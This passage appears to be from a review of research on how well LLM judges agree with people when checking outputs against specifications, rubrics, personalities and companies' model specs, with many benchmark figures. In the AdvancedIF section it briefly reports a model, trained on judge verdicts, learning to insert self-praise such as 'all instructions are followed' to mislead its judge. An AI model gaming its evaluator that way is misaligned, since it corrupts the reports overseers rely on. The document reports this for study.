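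On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the control clauses. Every interval for the difference included zero, so this only weakly suggests that the extra consensus among judges reduced their agreement with people. The HealthBench results are weak evidence because the edits touched only five of its 34 criteria and 15% of the scored items. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have produced wording that those judges in particular interpret the same way. SummEval and USR also mostly measure quality, and people might agree more easily on what a concrete requirement means.

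Agreement between judges also did not make each judge more consistent. With the rewritten SummEval rubric, Opus 5.5's scores differed between runs 11.3% of the time, up from 8.6%.

### Two models and two people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 judges in eight Indian languages, warns in its subtitle that consensus among LLMs is not human alignment. Mao's research-question study provides an example. Seven raters read summaries of later papers and labelled 90 questions as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. Five raters were models. The other two were a professional annotation team, counted as one rater, and a non-expert who had worked on one of the systems under test but didn't know which system had written each question.

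| Raters compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| Each model with the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Each model with the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The two newest models, from different companies, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions. Testing them only against each other would have given a kappa of 0.60, about three times their agreement with the professionals (0.21 for both). Models can also agree without sharing an interpretation, because avoiding the same label raises agreement by itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.71, but both hardly ever used the label "answered".

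The models matched the professionals at least as well as the non-expert did, so they weren't clearly worse than people at this task. Mao blames the labels, because two careful readers with written instructions and worked examples still applied them differently. The study has only two human raters, and judging whether research has answered a question is harder than checking most specifications, but a kappa of 0.17 between people means there was no settled human standard for a judge to match. For the next version, Mao plans to use fewer labels, define them by conditions a reader can check, and measure agreement between people before testing any judge.

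## How well LLM judges agree with people on explicit requirements

Most specifications ask for things that are easier to check than whether later research has answered a question, so people and LLM judges should agree on them more often. The early evidence that LLM judges agree with people came from a different task, picking the better of two chatbot answers.

### From chat preferences to 20 datasets

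*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, picked the better of two answers or called a tie, and GPT-4 did the same. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 81%.

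Those figures leave out ties, and also pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers switched places. These exclusions remove about a third of the comparisons. With all comparisons included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Choosing at random among the three verdicts would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in ability between the two chatbots, from 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was far better.

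A reader can prefer a response that doesn't meet the user's requirements. One MT-Bench question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Suppose one rewrite is lively but has a sentence starting with "The", and the other obeys the rule but is dull. A reader asked which one they prefer can correctly choose the lively one, even though it breaks the rule. If both rewrites break the rule, one of them can still win. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single verdict combines accuracy, relevance and creativity.

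Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, brings together 20 existing datasets with more than 70,000 rated items. They gave 11 models the instructions that the human raters had received, where these were available. GPT-4o had the best averages, a kappa of 0.28 for categories and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 for graded scores, but its results varied enormously:

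| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-4o's kappa | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Which output follows the instruction | 0.84 | |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Which output follows the instruction | 0.58 | |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is consistent with its article | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat | Two properties of replies in a conversation | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

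The human figure is one rater's agreement with the pooled answer. That answer apparently includes the rater's own vote, so the figure slightly overstates how well people agree.

Of these datasets, LLMBar comes closest to testing whether text matches a specification. In its adversarial pairs, the output that departs from the instruction has a misleading appeal, such as a more engaging tone. GPT-4o did clearly worse on these pairs, and the score of the open model Mixtral-8x22B dropped from 0.72 to 0.20. So a judge can look reliable at checking instructions when the better-written output is usually also the one that follows them.

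### People and judges on the same requirements

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It has 842 requests, with an average of 5.4 requirements each, and 6,011 outputs from 16 models. All the outputs for a given request come from the same model, so that judges can't rely on differences in writing style between models.

Some requests came with code that could check them. For the rest, two annotators independently labelled each requirement as met or not met, and a third person reviewed all their disagreements and about a third of the other cases. Before this review, the two annotators agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. A later cross-check reached 0.87, but the annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them.

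The benchmark also tests ranking. One output counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. Two further annotators had to confirm each pair, and 71% of the pairs passed this check. A judge's score for an output is the share of requirements it marks as met, and Kendall's tau measures how well these scores reproduce the human order. Favouring longer outputs wouldn't help, since the better output was longer in only 49% of pairs.

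These are results for some of the 22 judges, alongside people who had not worked on the labels:

| Rater | F1 on met requirements | F1 on violations | Ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
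| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

F1 on violations combines the share of violations that a rater catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 on met requirements does the same for the other label.

All the judges score well in the first column, but high scores are easy to get there because the labels mark 74.6% of requirements as met. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85, the same as Qwen-3-32B. In the second column, a judge that always answered "not met" would score about 0.41, which is higher than Qwen-3-32B's score.

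The two F1 scores and the share of met requirements are enough for a rough estimate of each rater's catch rate and false-alarm rate. (It is rough because the published scores are averages over requests.)

| Rater | Violations caught | Met requirements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 68% | about 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 60% | about 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | about 54% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 37% | about 4% |
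| Qwen-3-32B | about 24% | about 6% |

The judges differ mostly in how many violations they miss. Even the best one misses about four in ten, while people miss about three in ten. Suppose a model breaks a requirement in 10% of its outputs. A judge with Gemini 3 Pro's error rates would flag 10.5% of the outputs, close to the true rate, but more than four in ten of those flags would be false alarms.

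The study probably overstates the gap between people and judges, for two reasons. The people followed the original annotators' procedure, with a third person checking their work, so 0.755 measures a small team rather than a single rater. The judges also had to answer each checklist in a single pass.

### What makes requirements harder to check

Wen and colleagues found that judges did best on requirements about numbers and format. They did worst, and trailed people most, on style and on what the paper calls situation, such as writing as Churchill near the end of the Second World War.

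Judges' rankings got worse when requests had more requirements or conversations ran to four or more turns. They were also worse when requirements depended on one another, as in a sequence of steps or a rule that applies only under some condition.

Outputs from stronger models were also harder to rank, probably because they were better and more alike. A weak model might have the lighthouse keeper announce that he is lonely, which any judge should notice, while a strong one is more likely to break the requirement with a subtler line such as "the gulls are all the company I get". A judge that worked well on last year's outputs may therefore do worse on this year's.

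Most judges also got the priority of instructions wrong when a company's system prompt conflicted with the user's message. The system prompt was supposed to take precedence, but these judges preferred the output that obeyed the user, so they ranked outputs worse than chance on these requests (DeepSeek-V3.2's tau was −0.47). The evaluator can avoid this by deciding which instruction applies and putting only that one in the rubric.

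Judges generally agreed more closely with people when given a checklist. Gemini 3 Flash's tau was 0.572 when it marked each requirement and 0.513 when it compared whole outputs. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 0.395 and 0.288. A majority vote over seven runs raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen-3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.298.

The choice of judge matters less than the ranking scores suggest for one common use, picking the best of several drafts. Wen and colleagues had judges choose among eight drafts for each of 300 new requests. Gemini 3 Flash (tau 0.572) picked drafts that met 85.1% of their requirements, and Qwen-2.5-7B (tau 0.094) picked drafts that met 80.7%. The difference is modest given the gap in tau, presumably because most of the drafts already met most of their requirements.

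### Criteria that judges disagree on

RUBRICEVAL, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, has 3,486 judgements, each about whether one output meets one criterion. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, where people had written or verified them, and the outputs come from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Pan and colleagues first had four LLM judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answer whole checklists in one pass, then discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges reconsidered each remaining criterion separately and explained their answers. Criteria on which all four now agreed became the easy set, labeled with the shared verdict. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the explanations and gave their own verdicts. Criteria on which those two agreed became the hard set, and the researchers discarded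 the others.

| Judge | Easy set (2,034 items) | Hard set (1,452 items) | Part in building the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | | 0.85 | Set the labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 0.83 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 0.80 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | 0.76 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 0.74 | Set the labels |
| GPT-5.1 | | 0.72 | |
| o3-mini | 0.87 | 0.70 | |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.64 | |
| GPT-4.1 | | 0.63 | Selected the items |
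| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.56 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 0.56 | Selected the items |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | | |

The scores are balanced accuracies. They don't measure how often the judges err in everyday use, because both sets exclude the criteria on which the four judges agreed from the start. The benchmark includes only 3,486 of the 20,685 criteria in the source material.

The hard set also understates the accuracy of the four judges used to select it. They disagreed on every item, so at least one was wrong each time, and their average accuracy couldn't exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.56 therefore means that it was often wrong when these four judges disagreed, not that it is barely better than chance at checking requirements in general.

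Pan and colleagues also had two people check 160 of the labels, and their agreed verdicts matched 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with those two people would have scored only about 85% on that sample, so we can't tell from the top results whether o3 or Gemini 3 Pro is better or worse than a person.

When all four judges agree, they are probably right. Pan and colleagues tested them on 506 human-labeled items, which were either cases that had divided judges or adaptations of such cases. The judges matched the human labels 96.6% of the time when all four agreed, but their majority vote matched only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. An evaluator with limited reading time should start with the disputed items, although this will miss the shared errors described earlier.

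### One criterion at a time

Pan and colleagues also compared ways of asking. These are balanced accuracies on a sample from both sets:

| How the judge answered | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One criterion at a time, verdicts only | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| One criterion at a time, with reasoning | 0.77 | 0.82 |

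The benchmark's design favours the last row. GPT-4.1 helped set the easy set's labels by judging one criterion at a time with reasoning, so its close match to those labels under the same method (0.96) is expected. Qwen2.5-32B did not help set the labels, but the items still came from cases where the whole-checklist method had produced disagreement. On the hard set, judging one criterion at a time with reasoning gained only 4 to 5 points for either model. The direction of this gain agrees with the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, in which judges that saw all the questions together leaned towards answering yes.

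Judges' results were also closer to each other when they reasoned about each criterion separately. When three judges answered whole checklists about one small model's outputs without reasoning, GPT-4o marked 80% of the requirements as met and GPT-5.1 marked 55%. Under the criterion-by-criterion method, the gap between the highest and lowest judges shrank from 25 points to 12. A company could still improve its reported results substantially by changing judges.

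Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. Their study, from the research organisation RAND, compared automated graders with experts on school essays, biology answers, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and AI agents' attempts to order DNA. They measured the graders' average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale. A single prompt containing the whole rubric generally came closest to the experts' scores.

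Two of their methods split the rubric. In the first, a model broke a general rubric into weighted subcriteria, which raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.235. This is a poor analogy for checking a specification because the experts had not scored those subcriteria. The second method is more relevant. The biology answers had lists of 1 to 22 things to include, and the judge checked either the whole list at once or one item at a time.

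| Grader | Error with the whole list | Error with one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Three non-experts | 0.187 | |

Checking one item at a time helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. The study used only 48 answers, and the difference was large compared with the uncertainty only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study also measured the total score, in which a missed violation and a false alarm cancel out, while RUBRICEVAL counts both as errors. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their recommendations. A single prompt may be fine for estimating a total, but separate questions are safer when someone needs to know which requirement failed.

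*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with 15 judging methods on four datasets with human labels. Better methods helped weaker models more, and results on one dataset didn't always hold on another. These findings are another reason not to expect one best method.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

Human labels can also be used to train a judge to check requirements. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. One rubric, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, requires each trail name to be bold, italic and underlined. An annotator marked an output as failing because its headings were only bold.

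The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 4 Maverick to give such verdicts. They first trained it to reproduce the annotators' judgements and explanations on about 5,000 prompts, then trained it on about 14,000 more by rewarding each verdict that matched the expert's.

| Judge | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After imitating the annotators | 0.656 |
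| After practice with rewards | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, untrained | 0.723 |

After training, the model matched o3-mini, a reasoning model that had not been trained on these labels. The trained model is useful for a developer who needs millions of verdicts, but the result suggests that an evaluator can sometimes use a stronger general model instead of training one. The F1 scores don't show how many of the remaining errors were missed violations.

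The untrained judge was also easier to fool. When the researchers used judges' verdicts to train another model to follow instructions, that model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its outputs, which misled the judge. Training the judge helped, as did adding two criteria, one of which required outputs to be free of such self-praise. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs can therefore overstate its reliability on outputs from a model trained on its verdicts.

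AdvancedIF counts an output as a success only if it meets every criterion, so a judge's small errors add up. At the rates estimated for Gemini 3 Pro, a judge would catch 60% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of the requirements that are met. If its errors are independent, it would pass a lighthouse story that meets all six requirements with probability $0.95^6$, or 74%, and a story that fails exactly one with probability $0.4 \times 0.95^5$, or 31%.

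### Judges that flag too much

Studies from later in 2026 show that missed violations aren't the only problem. *PROBE* (2026) had a judge check whether AI agents had broken company policies, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 207 cases:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge caught 90% of the violations but also flagged 73% of the cases without one, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.59. The human annotators disagreed on just one case, so the task was clear.

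A strict prompt can also cause false alarms. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used an automated checker instructed to follow the rules strictly and judge conservatively. When the researchers read a sample of 200 outputs themselves, they found no clear violations. The checker had mostly flagged loosely specified matters such as conciseness or formatting. An evaluator who tells a lenient judge to be stricter should therefore measure false alarms as well as the share of real violations the judge catches.

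*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 200 records of AI agents writing software. The judges agreed strongly with the majority of three annotators on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, because they had to track every action through a long log. Checking a long report against a requirement that applies throughout would pose a similar problem.

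Those three judges date from 2025. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested how well newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, judge whether a text is faithful to the data it describes. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human labels, both on the 540 cases used to refine the judging prompt and on 108 others. The researchers refined the prompt using a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the tuning doesn't explain Opus 5's lead. Opus 5 cost too much to run on the full study, so the study's results come from Kimi K3, which agreed less well with the human labels.

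### Is a judge as good as another person?

The best support for LLM judges comes from studies in which a judge and people assess the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA*, six annotators each checked 30 answers for a specified violation. The judge agreed with them 87% of the time, and they agreed with each other 89% of the time. The HealthBench grader's agreement with physicians was within the range of physicians' agreement with one another. On InFoBench, GPT-4 matched the experts more often than crowdworkers did, and in the RAND study, GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts than non-experts were.

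Some of these results are weaker than they look. EUDAIMONIA's human comparison covers only 90 answers, which leaves a margin of roughly 0.14 on either side of the annotators' kappa of 0.76. The judge's 0.71 is well within that margin, so the judge could be as good as a person or noticeably worse. InFoBench and the RAND study compared the judge with people who were less qualified than those who set the standard. RAND's non-experts were three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants for the biology answers. After Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's lead was 3 points on the essays and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points on biology. This supports replacing an untrained reader with a judge, which Dev and colleagues estimate costs less than a thousandth as much, but it doesn't show that a judge can replace a second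 expert.

The main evidence that LLM judges fall short of people comes from IF-RewardBench, where the best judge's ranking score was well below the human one (0.609 against 0.755). He and colleagues also found that the judge did worse than a held-out person in all nine of their tests, although those tests covered code and text about software.

The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people in IF-RewardBench looks smaller when expressed as kappa. The estimated catch and false-alarm rates imply a kappa with the reference labels of about 0.59 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.67 for people. That difference of 0.08 is close to EUDAIMONIA's 0.05, so the two studies' results differ much less than their conclusions. People also had the advantage of a reviewer. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so a stronger judge may have closed the gap since then.

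The evidence therefore fits the view that the best LLM judges are slightly worse than a careful person at checking explicit requirements, and about as good as an untrained person. Other judges can do much worse, as DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading open model when Wen and colleagues tested it, caught only a little over half as many violations as people did. The gap also varies by requirement, and even the strongest judges trailed people most on style and role-playing.

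## How well LLM judges agree with people on character, style and behaviour

Suppose the parent also asks for the lighthouse keeper to be gruff but kind. A story could meet this requirement in many ways, such as by having him scold a lost sailor while drying the man's socks. A judge can often check the narrator by finding one phrase, but to check the keeper's character, it has to consider the whole story and decide how much kindness a gruff man can show before he stops being gruff. Judges also trailed people most on style in IF-RewardBench.

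When an LLM judge and a person disagree about whether the keeper is "gruff but kind", either may have misread the story, or both may have read it carefully but interpreted the phrase differently. To tell which, we need to know how well people agree with each other and what each rater saw.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

An overall score can hide shifts in a character's personality. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two short essays that GPT-4o wrote as someone who is neither an extrovert nor an introvert. Both essays average out as neutral. In the first, the writer has coffee, does some work and reads. In the second, the writer loves swapping ideas with friends, then suddenly wants to be alone.

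Shin and colleagues therefore split texts into sentences and had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 (very introverted) to 5 (very extroverted), dropping any that showed nothing about personality. They did the same for the other four "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality. One of their measures is the share of sentences that fit the requested character. Another is how steady the character is, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sentence scores:

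$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

A text gets 1 if all its sentences score 3, but 0 if half score 1 and half score 5, even though the average is the same.

To check GPT-4o's scores, six annotators compared 50 pairs of sentences for each trait. GPT-4o had given the two sentences in each pair different scores, and the annotators chose the one that showed more of the trait.

| Trait | GPT-4o with people (Kendall's tau) | People with each other (Fleiss' kappa) |
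|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Extraversion | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Agreeableness | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Emotional stability | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The columns use different statistics, but both convert roughly into the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. For conscientiousness, people agreed with each other on about 98% of pairs and GPT-4o agreed with them on about 88%, so most of the disagreement comes from the judge. For emotional stability, the figures are about 87% and 85%, so the judge was hardly worse than another person.

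The agreement is good, but the task was easier than judging a character. The annotators never rated a whole text, and they saw no pairs that GPT-4o had scored equally. Some traits also don't show in single sentences. "He put out a second cup" suggests loneliness only if the reader knows that the keeper lives alone. Shin and colleagues accept that sentence scores can miss context, and recommend using them alongside a score for the whole text.

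A specification can also be ambiguous. "Neither extroverted nor introverted" could describe someone who is mild all day, or someone who enjoys company and then needs a rest from it. When GPT-4o wrote essays as this character, the essays' average score was neutral (2.69), but only 40% of the sentences were. Most of the sentences are out of character under the first reading, but many of the essays may be fine under the second. More accurate sentence scores wouldn't show which reading the user meant.

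### Replies written for another personality

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice subtler mismatches. Each item in the main test has a personality description, a remark from another person and a reply. In the easy set, the judge scores the same reply against the right description and against its opposite, such as very open-minded and not at all open-minded. In the hard set, the wrong description involves a different trait.

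One hard item describes a woman who is warm, cooperative and keen to keep the peace. A friend congratulates her on finishing a book, and the matching reply thanks him for his kindness and support. A second reply, written for an extrovert, thanks him and offers to take him out for dinner and drinks that night. The third case pairs the first reply with a description of someone anxious and easily stressed.

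The judges gave each case a score from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues counted a group as right only if the matching case scored higher than every mismatched one, so a tie was a failure. They also compared the cases in pairs and gave half credit for ties. These are some of the results, alongside those of three graduate students who rated 50 groups from each set:

| Rater | Easy groups right | Hard groups right | Hard pairs, with half credit for ties |
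|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 75% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 97.0% | 44.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | 94.9% | 40.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5, asked directly | 77.8% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5, three-part scoring | 97.6% | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly | 55.2% | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1, three-part scoring | 93.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% |

Ties account for much of GPT-5.4's drop from 97.0% to 44.6%. Choosing at random without ties would get a third of the hard groups right, so Llama, at 3.9%, must have given the same score again and again. The human figure of 75% also can't be a strict count, because 75% of 50 groups is 37.5. The last column is therefore a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 is still clearly behind people there, by about 12 points.

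Some of the gap may come from the labels. Li and colleagues automatically label a reply written for a different trait as inconsistent, but people can be both warm and outgoing. The dinner invitation thanks the friend generously, so a reader could reasonably say that it fits the description of a warm, cooperative person, even though it is labelled inconsistent. The students did usually see a difference, giving matching cases an average of 4.21 and mismatched ones 2.24. But they agreed with each other less on the hard set (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57) than on the easy one (0.69). The hard set is evidently less clear to people too, though they still handled it better than the judges did.

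### What three-part scoring adds

Li and colleagues' method, PRISM, replaces the overall score with three questions. They ask what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person and how it uses language. Each question has three possible answers, written for the personality in question. For a warm, cooperative person, the second question offers a warm and accommodating manner (A), a flat or mixed one (B) and a blunt one (C). The program reads the probability that the judge gives to each answer, rescales the three to add up to 1, and averages the probability of A over the questions:

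$$\text{score} = \frac{q_{\text{aim}}(A) + q_{\text{manner}}(A) + q_{\text{language}}(A)}{3}$$

For example, a reply with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would score 0.5, and the low third probability would suggest a problem with its language. The answers appear in random order so that a judge's preference for one position doesn't favour A.

The method helped all three small judges, and Qwen2.5 even scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the hard pairs. Most of the gain seems to come from scoring with probabilities rather than from the three questions. When Li and colleagues had judges consider the same three aspects before giving an ordinary score from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4's share of hard groups rose only from 44.6% to 46.6%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 36.5% to 28.4%. Any one of the three questions, scored with probabilities, brought Qwen2.5 to about 62%, and combining all three added about six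 points more.

Most of PRISM's gain therefore probably comes from avoiding ties, as G-Eval's weighted scores do, and perhaps from answers that describe the personality concretely. The main comparison doesn't include a probability-weighted 1-to-5 score, which would have separated these explanations. On the easy set, Qwen2.5 tied on about 16% of pairs when asked directly and preferred the wrong description on about 6%. PRISM removed the ties and also cut wrong preferences to 2.4%, a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

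The separate scores can also be a useful hint about what went wrong. Three people labelled 450 replies on the same three aspects. They had also marked the aspect to which Llama 3.1 gave its lowest score as out of character 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset. PRISM needs the judge's token probabilities, so Li and colleagues ran it only on open models and couldn't show whether it would help GPT-5.4.

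### Rules that companies write for their models

AI companies also write specifications for how their models should behave with all users. OpenAI's is the most detailed public one. It mixes concrete rules with broad ones, such as taking an objective point of view or assuming that users have good intentions.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a model to choose between two values. Three judges then checked responses from OpenAI's models against the whole of OpenAI's model spec. On 5,000 responses, agreement among the judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

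Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 gave the same verdict on 67.5% of the responses. On about 23% of all responses, Claude flagged the response and o3 didn't, and on about 10%, o3 flagged it and Claude didn't, so a difference in strictness explains only part of the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues read cases where the judges disagreed and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than to carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicts with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both positions are defensible, so the specification would need to state whether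 an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

In another case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted the answer, but o3 counted it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. Clarifying in the document whether a teaching example counts as advice could resolve this disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues report no human labels alongside the kappa of 0.42, so it can't show how often any of the judges was wrong. They also don't report how many disagreements between judges came from ambiguous wording. Their requests were designed to bring values into conflict, so the judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones. Still, the choice of judge can greatly change the conclusion. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if a failure required objections from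 a majority of judges, and 49.4% of the time if it required only one.

Sometimes no response can satisfy the specification. If a user asks for information with both dangerous and legitimate uses, answering may break a safety rule while refusing breaks a rule to assume good intentions. A judge that fails every response to such a request may be right each time. The evaluator should then report a conflict in the specification, because counting these cases as model failures would be misleading.

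### Sixty responses and three annotators

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *SpecEval* against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one rule at a time. LLM judges produced their main results, including a compliance rate of about 76% for OpenAI's models when an OpenAI model was the judge. To compare the judges with people, they paid three annotators to label 60 responses against rules from OpenAI's specification.

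These are Cohen's kappas for each pair of raters:

| | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Annotator 2 | | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Annotator 3 | | | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

Ahmed and colleagues say the kappas are low because most of the responses complied. They therefore compare the kappas with each other and conclude that the judges agreed with each annotator at least as well as the other annotators did.

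The sample is too small to conclude much. Suppose two raters each mark six of the 60 responses as violations. If they agree on one violation, kappa is 0.07, and if they agree on two, it is 0.26. A rater who changed their mind about one or two responses could therefore reverse many of the comparisons in the table.

Annotator 3 also makes the judges look better. This person's agreement with every other rater, human or LLM, was roughly at chance level. Without Annotator 3, the other two people have a kappa of 0.23 with each other and an average of 0.21 with the judges, so the judges' advantage disappears. Annotator 3 may have been careless or may have understood the rules differently. Either way, the low human agreement in this study reflects one rater and a shortage of violations more than the difficulty of applying the rules. A better test would include many more responses that break a rule.

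Style isn't always hard to judge if the specification describes it in terms of features that a reader can point to. For example, OpenAI's rule on refusals says they should normally be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching, and Ahmed and colleagues found this straightforward to check. When someone asked for a message to trick a named person into giving away his details, GPT-4.1 refused in one short sentence and passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash lectured the user, and all the judges failed them.

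The other rule tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. A user wrote that a friend was lying unconscious beside a pool and asked how to perform CPR. Three models gave instructions, and all the judges marked these responses as violations because the advice was too detailed. Ahmed and colleagues say that the judges followed the rule's narrow language instead of its spirit. But a judge checking whether text matches a specification should largely do that, and the judges' explanations made it easy to find the problem, which is that the rule's requirements conflict. The rule's authors need to decide which requirement takes priority in an emergency.

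### Tasks with and without a target

It is easier to judge an output when there is something to compare it with. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people used chatbots to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people scored 54 submissions for each task. The table shows correlations between their scores:

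| Task | People with each other | GPT-5 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.387 | 0.575 |
| Job message | 0.280 | about 0.16 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.226 | about 0.16 |

Overall, the study found that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.301 and 0.298), but the results differed by task. GPT-5 did better than a typical person when it could see the target picture and worse on both writing tasks. This holds even if the judge was compared with the raters' average, with which a fourth rater like the other three would have correlations of about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.32. But with only 54 submissions per task, a measured correlation of 0.16 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so GPT-5 might be as good as a person on either writing task.

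LLM judges have difficulty matching the raters on the acronyms in large part because people's tastes in humour differ. The raters had to decide how funny "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films" is, and even a more capable judge can't agree closely with all of them.

The result for the job message is harder to interpret because GPT-5 and the human raters had different information. GPT-5 received the job description and the instructions that participants had followed, including whom to address and what name to sign. The raters did not see the job description, so only GPT-5 could notice if a message repeated the advertisement almost word for word. The raters were scoring how natural, professional, persuasive and well written the message was, so the result concerns quality more than match to the specification. A checklist of the instructions would probably have produced much higher agreement.

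The same study includes a cleaner test of whether a model can recognize a style of behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled participants' messages to the chatbot as either directive, such as "try again", or collaborative, such as asking it to keep an animal theme but make the joke funnier. On a sample of 100 messages, three people had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 among themselves, while the model's Cohen's kappa with them was 0.27. People found the distinction reasonably clear, so more of the disagreement probably comes from the model or its prompt. The prompt cut the chatbot's previous reply to 400 characters, which could have removed the idea that a collaborative message was building on.

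### When the judge and the people answer different questions

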